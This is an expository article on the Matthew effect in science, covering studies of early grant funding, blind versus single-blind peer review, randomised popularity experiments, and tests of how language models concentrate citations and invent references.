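A researcher of average quality had a 36 percent chance of applying again within five years with early funding and a 29 percent chance without it. These probabilities correspond to rates of about 0.089 and 0.069 a year, so early winners applied again about 30 percent faster. If both groups had the same chance of success per application, the difference in applications would raise a success rate of 18 percent to about 22 percent, which is more than enough to explain the difference near the funding cutoff.

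Early funding did not raise reviewers' scores in the model, and may have lowered them slightly. Traag and colleagues concluded that the Matthew effect in funding comes mainly from who applies again rather than from reviewers who favour past winners. The evidence is stronger for the effect on applications, which stayed positive under different assumptions and at every funder they modelled separately except Michael Smith Health Research BC, a provincial funder in Canada, where it was close to zero. The effect on scores changed sign at some funders when Traag and colleagues assumed that citations and reviews were less closely tied to quality.

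The Dutch results fit less well, because winners there also did much better after applying. Dutch reviewers may have given more weight to earlier awards than reviewers elsewhere, or the Veni grant may have paid for work that improved the next proposal. Bol and colleagues had no direct measure of whether reviewers favoured earlier winners, so they inferred it from who won.

Traag and colleagues could follow applicants only within a single funder, because the six funders extracted the data themselves and, for privacy reasons, shared only averages and totals about each person's publications. A rejected scientist who moved abroad or won a grant from another funder therefore looks the same in the data as one who gave up. This probably exaggerates the effect, since rejected applicants have more reason than winners to try another funder.

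### What the grants produced

Most of the evidence suggests that the first grant did little to make winners more productive, so a gain in productivity may not justify their later grants. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied applications for standard NIH research grants between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. Bol and colleagues also found no difference between applicants just above and just below the funding line in publications, citations or h-index, a measure that combines the two.

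This does not mean that the money was wasted, since Jacob and Lefgren thought that scientists who were denied an NIH grant might have found funding elsewhere. In that case, the comparison was not between funded and unfunded scientists. The finding still suggests that funders would lose little scientific output if they swapped applicants just above the funding cutoff for those just below it.

In a more recent British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026), early winners also went on to receive more research income, but did not differ significantly from losers in publications or citations. The study covered 814 people who had reached the last stage of early-career competitions at the Medical Research Council. Stavropoulou and Viney gave more weight to losers who resembled winners in age, past funding, publications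 and other recorded characteristics, rather than looking only at applicants near the funding line. This weighting cannot adjust for anything the council's panels noticed but did not record. The study also left out 45 rejected applicants who had won an early-career award elsewhere, which removed some of the most successful losers and probably increased the difference in income.

Among women, winners received more citations than losers, while among men there was no clear difference. One possible reason is the protected time and mentoring that came with the funding, which women praised in interviews. Of the 24 women interviewed, 14 had taken maternity leave during their awards. But this difference between the sexes may be due to chance. On the study's main citation measure, the estimated effects were 0.155 for women and −0.053 for men, a difference of 0.208 with a standard error of about 0.12.

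### Whether rejection improves later work

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, found that junior scientists who narrowly missed NIH funding did not fall behind narrow winners in every way, contrary to what one would expect if an early award helps a career. Among applicants from 1990 to 2005, they compared 561 whose scores were just good enough for funding with 623 who had just missed it. Before the decision, the groups did not differ significantly on any of ten measures, including publications, citations and years of experience.

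Narrowly missing a grant raised a scientist's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over the next ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. But among those who remained, near misses published about as many papers as winners, and in the first five years 16.1 percent of their papers were among the top 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent of the winners' papers. They did this with $0.27 million less NIH money per person, and their citation advantage persisted in the following five years.

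Wang and colleagues considered two explanations. Rejection might have taught people something or made them more determined, or it might have driven out the weaker scientists and left a stronger group. To test the second, they removed winners who had published many papers but few highly cited ones until the two groups' dropout rates were equal. The near misses still did better, so Wang and colleagues concluded that selection alone could not explain the gap and that failure seemed to have made the survivors stronger. Better collaborators, changes of topic and moves to other institutions did not account for the difference either.

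Their test does not rule out a less obvious kind of selection. Imagine a group of 100 narrow winners and an otherwise identical group of 100 near misses. In each group, 20 people write papers that average 10 citations, and the other 80 write papers that average 5. Neither the grant nor the rejection affects anyone's work. Five years later, 20 winners apply again, for reasons unrelated to their citations. Only 10 near misses apply again, all of them among the 20 with more citations.

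The 20 winners who reapply include four from the highly cited group, so they average 6 citations. The near misses who reapply average 10. Rejection only discouraged scientists with fewer citations from reapplying, but a researcher who looks only at people who reapplied would conclude that it had made scientists much better.

Removing the least successful winners does not solve the problem. If the researcher drops the 10 reapplying winners with the fewest citations, that leaves four who average 10 citations and six who average 5. The winners' average rises from 6 to 7, still well below the near misses' 10, because all the near misses are highly cited and only four of the remaining winners are.

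Traag and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulation in which quality affected citations but early funding did not. They let 20 percent of winners reapply regardless of citations, but only the most cited 10 percent of losers. Among those who reapplied, failure appeared to help, even though winners and losers near the line did not differ when everyone was counted. Statisticians call this collider bias because two separate causes, here funding and citations, both affect who gets into the sample.

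Selection among near misses is also hard to detect from earlier records. Wang and colleagues found that the winners and near misses who stayed in the NIH system had similar records before the funding decision. But if near misses decide whether to continue based on how their next few papers do, selection can still make the two groups differ later.

The simulation shows only that selection could produce the pattern, and its assumption that losers reapply only if they are highly cited is extreme. The six funders' records provide some evidence that such selection happened. Among applicants near the line who later reapplied, early losers' papers from between the two applications averaged 6.35 times the normal citations for their field and year, while early winners' papers averaged 3.90 times. When Traag and colleagues looked at everyone near the line, whether or not they had reapplied, winners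 and losers received about the same number of citations after the first decision. If rejection generally improved people's work, the losers should have been cited more in this comparison too.

This could still fit with the idea that failure helps if rejection improved the work of those who persisted and damaged the work of those who did not, leaving the average unchanged. Traag and colleagues had only summary figures for each applicant and could not follow individual papers closely enough to test this.

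Their larger model was also inconclusive. It suggested that early funding increased later citations, the opposite of the setback effect, but the estimate became negative when they assumed that citations tracked quality more closely.

The eLife reviewers mostly found the argument about selection convincing, and one thought Traag and colleagues should have gone further, because the replication seemed to depend on a single funder. The difference was statistically significant only at the Austrian Science Fund, which readers could easily miss in the statement that the effect "replicates, but is not robust". Another reviewer questioned the five-year period, because Traag and colleagues had found no setback effect at any funder over ten years, whereas Wang and colleagues had found one in both halves of a ten-year period. This reviewer suggested that the five-year result might instead arise because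 many early-career awards require winners to start a new line of research, which may take several years to attract citations.

The reviewers also questioned the model of quality. It leaves out the rise of new fields and funders' decisions to favour them, either of which could help one group of applicants for reasons unrelated to their ability. It also assumes that a few people are far better than everyone else, which one reviewer thought might not be realistic.

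None of the six funders was the NIH, so rejection may still have affected American biomedical scientists differently. But Wang and colleagues' comparison of survivors could be affected by the same kind of selection, and their estimates from the stricter near-line analysis were only just significant, with p-values of 0.041 and 0.046. Even if they are right, deliberately rejecting good applicants would be a poor way to help them, as Wang and colleagues warned, because many would leave.

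### Inviting rejected applicants back

If losers fall behind partly because they stop applying, funders could encourage them to reapply. Bol and colleagues proposed telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, because someone who missed by one place may wrongly think their chances are poor. Traag and colleagues suggested mentoring, detailed feedback and a faster route for highly ranked proposals that just missed out. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research already give bridge grants to some such applicants. This may be why near misses there did at least as well as winners, but the numbers were small and nobody has tested the effect of the grants separately.

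Funders can also widen the gap if they mainly encourage past winners to apply again. Luxembourg's fund encourages follow-up applications, and Traag and colleagues thought this might partly explain why its early winners did so much better than its near misses.

If the budget stays the same, each additional applicant who wins a grant displaces another, and more applications take more time to write and review. The case for inviting rejected applicants to reapply is strongest for those just below the funding cutoff, whose proposals were about as good as some that the funder accepted.

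Bol and colleagues also asked whether funders should stop giving reviewers information about past awards, a milder measure than hiding applicants' names. Withholding this information would help most where reviewers favour past winners, as they may have done in the Netherlands, but it would do little for people who never apply again.

### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals and accept the outstanding ones, and the funder draws lots among those in between. Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded some exploratory grants by choosing at random among proposals that meet its criteria. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when proposals near the funding line are too close to separate.

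Traag and colleagues thought that lotteries could reduce the reputational effects of early funding. If everyone knows that a winner was lucky, the award is weaker evidence that she is better than the people who lost. But their results suggest that reputation was not the main cause of the gap, at least among the funders they studied. Even with a lottery, only the winners get the money, and the losers have to decide whether to try again. A lottery might help with that decision if the funder tells losers that their proposals were good enough to enter the draw.

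Lotteries would also make it easier to measure the effects of grants. In a near-miss comparison, researchers have to assume that chance separated the two groups, but a lottery guarantees it. They could then compare all the entrants for years afterwards, including those who never applied again. The results would still apply only to proposals good enough to enter the draw but not good enough to win outright.

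### Fewer large grants or more small ones

Bol and colleagues suggested that smaller grants for more people could reduce inequality without making science less efficient, especially in fields where equipment is cheap. Whether this works depends on how much each additional dollar produces. If a scientist's output grows with the square root of her funding, four times as much money produces twice as much work. One grant of $1 million would then produce 1 unit of output, while two grants of $500,000 would produce about 0.71 units each, or 1.41 in total. Splitting the money would still produce more if the second scientist were only half as productive as the first.

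Now suppose each laboratory must spend $400,000 on equipment and staff before it can do any research. The single laboratory has $600,000 left and produces 0.77 units, while the two smaller ones have $100,000 each and produce 0.63 between them. The larger grant is then better, even if both scientists are equally good.

The evidence for smaller grants is suggestive but incomplete. *Big Science vs. Little Science* found that Canadian researchers with larger grants had more impact, but that funding accounted for at most 28 percent of the differences in impact between them. This weak relationship does not quite show that extra money does little for a particular researcher. If the funder gave more to people who were already better, though, even the weak relationship would overstate what the money achieved. The paper also cites earlier work in which the productivity of NIH-funded researchers stopped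 rising at about $700,000 a year. The Canadian study found no such plateau, but its grants were all far smaller than that.

Concentrating funding may still make sense if a funder wants the largest possible results from particular scientists. *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* found that life scientists with larger grants produced more articles and more emerging topics. They had also performed better before receiving the grants, so the study cannot show how much of their output the money caused. It recommended giving more to people with strong records only if the funder is willing to ignore the overall return on its investment. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* argues more generally that able researchers should win more often, so some repeated success is appropriate. Near-miss studies do not contradict this, because they provide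 little evidence on whether a funder should move money from its strongest applicants to its weakest.

Shorter grants are another way to spread money. One of the eLife reviewers suggested four-year fellowships instead of five-year ones, which would fund a quarter more fellowships with the same budget and give people more chances to be lucky. The reviewer acknowledged that scientists would spend more time on applications and have less secure jobs.

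A cap on grant funding per person would affect only the best-funded investigators. In 2017 the NIH considered limiting each investigator to the equivalent of three standard research grants, but it dropped the plan after strong opposition and directed money to early-career scientists instead. Funding inequality among investigators fell between 2018 and 2020, though not quite to its 2013 level. Lauer attributed the fall partly to the attention given to early-career investigators and partly to slower budget growth than around 1998.

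## Randomised experiments on success and status

Near-miss comparisons assume that chance separated winners from losers. In a randomised experiment, the researcher ensures this by choosing at random which songs, projects or papers get an advantage. If the two groups later differ by more than luck would explain, the researcher can attribute the difference to the advantage. Some researchers have tested cumulative advantage by giving some items early popularity. Others have tested for a status effect by changing the author's name on the same piece of work.

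### The same songs in separate worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Most of the participants came from a website for teenagers. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others into eight "worlds", and these participants also saw how many times earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song began with no downloads in every world.

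The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. In the first version, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, the most downloaded song came first. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, gave these results for people who saw the counts:

| | Random order | Ranked by downloads |
|---|---|---|
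| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient of downloads across the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

In the second version, the Gini coefficient was 0.19 among people who could not see the counts. It would have been about 0.12 by chance if all the songs had been equally appealing, so differences in taste produced little inequality until people could see what others had chosen.

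The counts also made success harder to predict. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the group without counts. Unpredictability was about 50 percent greater when the songs were ranked, but the increase was not quite statistically significant.

Quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues measured it by a song's popularity among people who could not see the counts. The best songs seldom flopped and the worst seldom became hits, but those in between could end up almost anywhere. In a Pólya urn that starts with one ball of each colour, by contrast, every final share is equally likely. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds, the averages from the two versions had a correlation of 0.93. A song's appeal therefore largely determined its average success, but not its success in any one world.

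"Quality" here means popularity with a particular audience. In a third experiment, Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 people who were older on average than earlier participants and less likely to live in the United States. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight ranked worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the new experiment's two worlds. Inequality was about the same as before, but success seemed more predictable. Salganik and Watts suspected this was because people who saw the counts now listened to 7.2 songs each instead of 3.5, so good songs were less likely to go unheard. That explanation is little more than a guess, because the experiment had only two worlds.

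The ranked version cannot separate the effect of the counts from the effect of a song's place on the list. List position increases attention to scientific papers even when the order is accidental, so it probably helped the leading songs too. In the first version, the songs were in random order, and the counts still increased inequality.

In another experiment, with 12,207 participants, the researchers reversed the true order of popularity. Most songs then became popular or unpopular in line with the false counts, but the very best recovered in the long run. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how this can happen if enough people choose what they think is best, regardless of its popularity. Suppose that 70 percent of listeners copy a random earlier download, 20 percent always choose the better of two songs, and 10 percent always choose the other. If the better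 song starts with 10 percent of the downloads, the next listener has a 27 percent chance of choosing it, and its share rises towards two-thirds. But it takes the lead only when total downloads have grown about 60-fold. A scientist whose career depends on being noticed within a few years might not benefit from a correction this slow.

### Arbitrary head starts

Music Lab was an artificial market, whereas *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments that gave random head starts to people on four real websites. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes the experiments in detail.

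| Website | Sample | Head start given at random | Later success without it | Later success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | 200 new projects with no funding | A donation | 39% attracted other donors | 70% attracted other donors |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 new reviews with no ratings | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 positive ratings |
| Wikipedia | 521 of the most productive 1% of editors | An award | Fewer later awards | More later awards |
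| Change.org (petitions) | 200 recent petitions | 12 signatures | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 signatures |

The Kickstarter projects that received a gift later attracted 2.49 other donations on average, compared with 1.11 for the rest. The experiment does not show whether donors took the first gift as a sign of quality or preferred not to be the first to give.

Larger gifts had diminishing returns. In a second Kickstarter experiment, 32 percent of projects that received nothing from the researchers found at least one other donor. The share rose to 74 percent for projects with one initial donor, who gave 1 percent of the funding goal, and to 87 percent for projects with four such donors. The difference between one and four donors was not statistically significant.

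Part of this slowdown is inevitable, because the share of projects that find a donor cannot exceed 100 percent. But if later donations arrive at random, at the same average rate for every project in a group, the three percentages imply averages of about 0.39, 1.35 and 2.04 donations per project. The first donor therefore added 0.96 later donations on average, and the next three together added only 0.69. If donations followed Price's model of citations, in which each citation raises the chance of the next by the same amount, those three donors would have added about 2.9. A head start on Kickstarter mattered most for getting noticed at all. Van de Rijt and colleagues concluded that cumulative advantage may not produce extreme inequality without differences in quality or other structural advantages.

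The petition result could have been due to chance (p = 0.079). To check it, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, posted 400 petitions asking American states to raise taxes to reduce inequality, and gave each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from real supporters. Not counting people who signed more than one petition, petitions that started with 5 signatures gained 0.47 more on average, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. This effect was tiny, at about one additional signature for every 150 initial ones, and it was not significant when repeat signers were included.

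The initial signatures were too few to put a petition on the site's list of popular petitions, so the experiment measured only the effect of seeing a higher signature count. In science, a well-cited paper also appears in more reference lists and search results, and this extra visibility could matter more than the citation count itself.

Early bad luck may have a smaller effect than early good luck. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues took more than 100,000 comments on a website and gave some of them a random positive or negative first vote. Comments with a positive first vote were more likely to attract further positive votes. A negative first vote led to more negative votes, but also to enough positive ones to cancel them out. But readers can correct a bad vote only if they still see the comment, and a rejected paper may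 have few readers.

### A laureate, a novice or no name

Unlike these experiments, *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) involved a famous author. It used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university who had 42. An editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper and received 534 reports. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some neither.

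The name also affected whether researchers agreed to review the paper. Among those who answered the invitation, 38.5 percent agreed when it named Smith, 30.7 percent when it named nobody and 28.5 percent when it named Inoua. The last two figures did not differ significantly.

People who agree to review a laureate's paper may already admire him, so the main comparison covered 313 reviewers whose invitations did not name an author. They could learn the author's name only from the manuscript, if it appeared there.

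| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Suppose an editor asks two reviewers, who decide independently, and rejects the paper if either recommends rejection. At these rates, the paper would avoid rejection 60 percent of the time under Smith's name, 27 percent with no name and 12 percent under Inoua's.

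Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings to the paper's organisation and to its figures and tables, which were identical in every version. Merton's reasoning could justify treating a laureate's record as some evidence that his work is sound, since reviewers cannot check everything, but they could judge these features by looking. Huber and colleagues compared the higher ratings to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing improves people's opinion of everything connected with it.

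The disadvantage for Inoua is less certain than the advantage for Smith. Reviewers who accepted an invitation that named Inoua judged the paper less harshly than those who saw the name only on the manuscript. Because invitations ordinarily name the author, this leniency would offset part of the penalty, and the remaining difference from anonymous review was not statistically significant.

The experiment involved one paper at one journal, and few pairs of co-authors differ as much in fame as these two. Reviewers knew their reports would be part of a study of peer review, but not how the experiment was designed. The result shows that a name can have a very large effect, but it is little evidence of how much smaller differences in fame matter, such as that between a well-known professor and a slightly less well-known one.

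### Committees that saw names and committees that did not

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, studied smaller differences in status across 500 papers submitted to a computer-science conference on web search and data mining. They randomly assigned half the programme committee to single-blind review, in which reviewers can see the authors' names but authors cannot see the reviewers' names, and the other half to double-blind review, in which both are hidden. Nearly every paper had two reviewers from each half.

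Single-blind reviewers volunteered to read fewer papers than double-blind reviewers, an average of 19.9 compared with 24.9, and favoured papers from leading universities and companies. Their odds of recommending acceptance were 1.63 times as high if a paper had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if it had an author from a top university, and 2.10 times as high if it had one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. A paper that otherwise had a 30 percent chance of a recommendation to accept would have a 41 percent chance with a famous author and a 47 percent chance with an author from one of those companies.

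The average score was about the same in both halves of the committee, so authors' names mostly changed which papers reviewers favoured. Because a conference has a limited number of places, accepting a paper because of its author takes a place from another paper.

These estimates may be too high. Tomkins and colleagues adjusted for each paper's quality using its double-blind reviewers' scores, but these were a poor measure of quality, since two double-blind reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors submitted better papers, some of the quality that the scores missed would look like an effect of the name. Comparing single-blind and double-blind reviewers' scores for the same famous authors' papers would avoid this problem. Reviewers also chose which papers to volunteer for, so the two groups may have had different expertise on the same paper. The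 experiment ended before the final decisions, so it does not show how many acceptances would have changed.

Tomkins and colleagues described several earlier experiments, with mixed results:

- Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single- or double-blind review. Authors at middle-ranking institutions did better when reviewers could see their names, but there was no significant difference for those at the top or bottom. Simple favouritism towards prestige would have helped the top group most.
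- Okike and colleagues sent a made-up paper, supposedly by two past presidents of a surgeons' academy, to reviewers for an orthopaedics journal. Of the 119 who completed a review, those who saw the names were more favourable.
- Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names from obscure institutions. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine.

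The last experiment is well known but hard to interpret, because Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names. The journals might have rejected many of those as well.

### Blind review and its limits

Some conferences have tried to reduce the advantage of well-known authors by hiding names from reviewers. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) covers 5,027 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that switched to double-blind review in 2018. Scores for the most prestigious authors fell after the switch. Papers that ICLR rejected under single-blind review later received more citations than those it rejected under double-blind review, which suggests that reviewers got better at identifying weak papers. But the study compares different years rather than randomly assigned groups,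 and machine learning was changing quickly.

Optional anonymity may have less effect. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2023), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities*, studied a policy of encouraging authors to remove their names. For authors of middling prestige, positive reviews fell by 1.8 percent and acceptances by 4.6 percent. For the most prestigious authors, who have the least reason to hide their names, the declines were 1 percent and 2.2 percent, and neither was statistically significant.

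Removing the names from a manuscript does not always hide who wrote it. Tomkins and colleagues cited an automated method that identified authors with 40 to 50 percent accuracy, rising to 80 percent for people who had published at least 100 papers. Blinding therefore works worst for established authors, who gain the most from being recognised. In 2011 the American Economic Association announced that it would stop using double-blind review, partly because anonymity had become hard to maintain.

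Preprints make this problem worse. A reviewer can often find the authors by searching for a paper's title, and may already have read the paper under their names. Huber and colleagues kept their manuscript off the internet until they had finished collecting reports, so reviewers who weren't shown the authors' names knew less about who wrote it than many reviewers do in ordinary double-blind review. Banning preprints during review would protect anonymity, but it would delay useful results and make authors more likely to be scooped. Huber and colleagues still favoured double-blind review because it lets reviewers choose not to find out who wrote a paper. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) also recommended keeping double-blind review at software conferences, where it added little administrative work.

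Blind review can give an unknown author a fairer chance of acceptance, but once the paper is published, readers see the author's name when they decide what to read and cite.

### The draw of reviewers

Blind reviewers still disagree with one another. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees. According to Tomkins and colleagues, the results implied that only 38 to 64 percent of accepted papers would have been accepted again. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the two committees disagreed on about 23 percent of them.

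Committees that reject most papers will agree on many of them even by chance. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and they disagree on 23 out of 100, each accepts 25, and the other rejects 11 or 12 of those. Nearly half of the accepted papers therefore depend on which committee reads them. Two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on 37 or 38 papers, so the reviews did carry some information.

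Adding reviewers would reduce the noise, but slowly. If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.38, as at the web-search conference, the average scores of two groups of four reviewers would have a correlation of about 0.71. Using groups of eight would raise this to 0.83 but double the work.

This luck could start a cumulative advantage. If two students submit equally good papers, each with an even chance of acceptance, half the time one will be accepted and the other rejected. The experiments did not follow the authors' later careers, and evidence from grants suggests that the effect of one early success varies widely.

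Luck also matters less to people who can submit more papers. If each borderline paper has a 50 percent chance of acceptance, a large laboratory that submits four has a 94 percent chance of at least one acceptance. A student who submits only one has a 50 percent chance of having nothing accepted from a year's work.

### Promoting papers on social media

Papers shared widely on social media tend to receive more citations, but they may be shared because they are better or more topical. The fisheries scientist Trevor Branch and colleagues, who had large followings on Twitter, tested whether sharing itself increases citations, using articles from 11 journals. They chose five articles at random from the same journal and month, tweeted about one, and kept the other four for comparison, repeating this until they had tweeted about 110 articles.

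Immediately after the tweets, people downloaded the promoted articles about three times as often as the others. Three years later, the promoted articles had 7 percent more citations in one database and 12 percent more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, and it tested a tweet from one prominent scientist rather than a long campaign.

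In an earlier trial of 112 articles on heart and chest surgery, Jessica Luc and colleagues reported that the articles they promoted on Twitter gained an average of 3.1 citations in a year, compared with 0.7 for the rest. It would be surprising if a few tweets more than quadrupled citations, and the longer trial found nothing close to that. Most people who see a tweet are not about to write a paper on the same subject, so promotion can bring an article many more readers without many more citations.

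## Tests of language models that choose citations

Researchers increasingly ask language models to find papers and draft literature reviews. A model that drafts a review also picks the references, whereas a tweet or a famous name can only draw attention to a paper. Human readers' different tastes spread their citations out to some extent, but if thousands of researchers consult the same few models, any preference those models share could direct all those researchers to the same papers.

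Some of the models' references reach print, as the invented ones show. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, cite an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one fabricated reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023. A reference that matches no known work may come from a model or from human error, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates the probability of each. Real references chosen by a model are harder to trace because nothing in the published paper marks them.

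### Ten citations from thirty papers

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested whether models concentrate citations even when they cannot see which papers are famous. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, a range chosen to exclude obscure papers and classics. Each request gave a model 30 of the papers, drawn at random, and asked it to write a short review or position piece citing at most ten of them. The model saw the real titles and abstracts, but with invented surnames, randomly reassigned years, and no journals or citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received the same 120 requests.

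Some papers would collect more citations than others even if a model chose at random. Suppose a model sees the same ten papers ten times and cites one each time. An equal split would give each paper one citation, but with random choices the most cited paper would receive 2.7 on average. Three citations for one paper would therefore not indicate a preference, but eight would. Alemohammad and colleagues computed this baseline for their own test by replacing each model's choices with random ones from the same 30 papers, keeping the number of citations the same.

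If the models had chosen at random, the most-cited tenth of the papers would have received 15.6 percent of the citations. The actual share was between 23.3 and 30.2 percent, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at the upper end, cited its 12 most-cited papers about 30 times each, although the average paper appeared in only 30 of the 120 panels. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited. A paper that appears 30 times, with a one-in-three chance of being cited each time, would go uncited only about once in 190,000 cases.

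Without the limit of ten citations, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked random. The preference may therefore have much less effect in a long survey than in a short introduction.

### Shared preferences

The eleven models largely favoured the same papers. The correlation between two models' preferences averaged 0.65, and models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same company. In 2.5 percent of cases all eleven cited a paper they were offered, and in 19 percent none did. If each model had independently cited a third of the papers at random, these figures would have been about 0.0006 percent and 1 percent.

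Using several companies' models would therefore reduce the concentration of citations only modestly. Two random lists of ten papers from the 120 share 0.83 papers on average. Two lists by the same model shared about 0.50 more papers than that, and two lists from an even mixture of all eleven models shared 0.36 more, so mixing removed only 28 percent of the excess. If the models had been equally selective but had unrelated preferences, mixing would have removed over 90 percent. The best mixture Alemohammad and colleagues could find still left about 55 percent of the excess, and its improvement came mainly from dropping the eight models that concentrated citations most. The model that concentrated citations least left about 60 percent on its own.

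The models had no information about anyone's reputation, so this is not the Matthew effect that Merton described. They tended to choose papers on the core methods of distillation over papers that applied it to subjects such as speech. When Alemohammad and colleagues moved the titles and abstracts to different records, GPT-5 mini, one of the OpenAI models, still tended to choose the same text. Rewording the abstracts hardly changed its choices. The invented surnames explained about 5 percent of the variation in how often this model cited each paper, although they carried no information.

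Past fame could still have influenced the models indirectly. Their training data may have included these papers, along with many others that cite them, and the models may have learned from it which kinds of paper get cited. Rewording an abstract does not rule this out, because a model might recognise a paper from its ideas. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models learned past citation habits or arrived separately at similar judgements of what a citable paper looks like.

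### The comparison with experts

To check whether any competent reader would have favoured the same papers, Alemohammad and colleagues asked eight researchers who knew the field to choose from the same panels. Between them, the eight completed 53 of the 120 requests.

| Who chose, on the same 53 requests | Top tenth's share of citations | Share expected by chance | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|---|
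| Models writing reviews or position pieces | 24.5% to 31.9% | 18.7% | 8 to 26 |
| Models only listing papers | 22.9% to 34.5% | about 18.2% | 6 to 53 |
| Experts only listing papers | 18.9% | 18.7% | 2 |

The experts' choices were close to random, while models given the same task still concentrated citations. But one expert completed 41 of the 53 requests, so the human result mostly reflects that person's choices. Combining the experts' answers could also have hidden strong preferences that differed between experts.

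The task may have made the experts look less selective than they are. They had only the general topic of knowledge distillation or model compression, with no argument to support, and careless choices would have looked much like broad tastes. Scientists' citations in real papers are highly concentrated. The comparison therefore makes it less likely that the models were just recognising what every expert would see, but it does not show that replacing human authors with models would make citations more unequal.

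### Models citing papers by models

Alemohammad and colleagues also examined what might happen as models' own papers enter the literature. They ran the test for 12 rounds with eight of the models, adding the 120 papers generated in each round to the pool for the next. By the last round, the pool contained the original 120 papers and 1,320 generated ones.

In the first round, a model cited 33 percent of the real papers it saw. In the last round, it cited 63 percent on average, but a typical panel contained only 2.4 real papers, down from 30. The number of real papers in each reference list therefore fell from nearly ten to about 1.5. The percentage rose partly because each real paper competed with fewer other real papers. Within the same round, most models cited a given real paper more often when fewer other real papers appeared beside it.

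The rounds did not create the feedback in Price's model, because a citation never made a paper more likely to appear in a later panel. No one retrained the models either, so the experiment does not test the longer loop that Castellacci and colleagues describe, in which papers written with AI become training data for later models, which then reproduce the same patterns. The models agreed closely on which real papers to cite (a correlation of 0.68) but only weakly on which generated ones (0.20). This may be because they learned shared habits from the real literature, but each model also distinguished less sharply between the generated papers, which could also have lowered the agreement.

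### References from memory

Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, tested more directly whether a model favours papers that are already famous. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the title, authors, journal, year and abstract of 10,000 published papers, and asked it to suggest as many references as each paper had. GPT-4o could not search, so it relied on what it had retained from training.

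Only about 43 percent of the 274,951 references GPT-4o suggested matched a real work. Of these, about 90 percent were among the most-cited 10 percent of papers in their field and year. Over 60 percent were in the top 1 percent, more than twice the proportion in the papers' actual reference lists. Famous papers may be easier to name correctly, which would make them more common among the matched references. But the matched references had more citations than an equal number of the most-cited references from each paper's own list.

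The suggestions were about as close to each paper's subject as the references its authors had chosen, so GPT-4o was not simply listing famous papers on any topic. An earlier test on AI conference papers that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended suggests that GPT-4o had not just memorised reference lists either. That test, reported in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025), also found a stronger preference for highly cited work than human authors showed.

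A model may recall a paper because many other texts mention it, in which case old citations lead to new ones. This would be cumulative advantage. But famous papers may also be more useful, and neither test controlled for quality.

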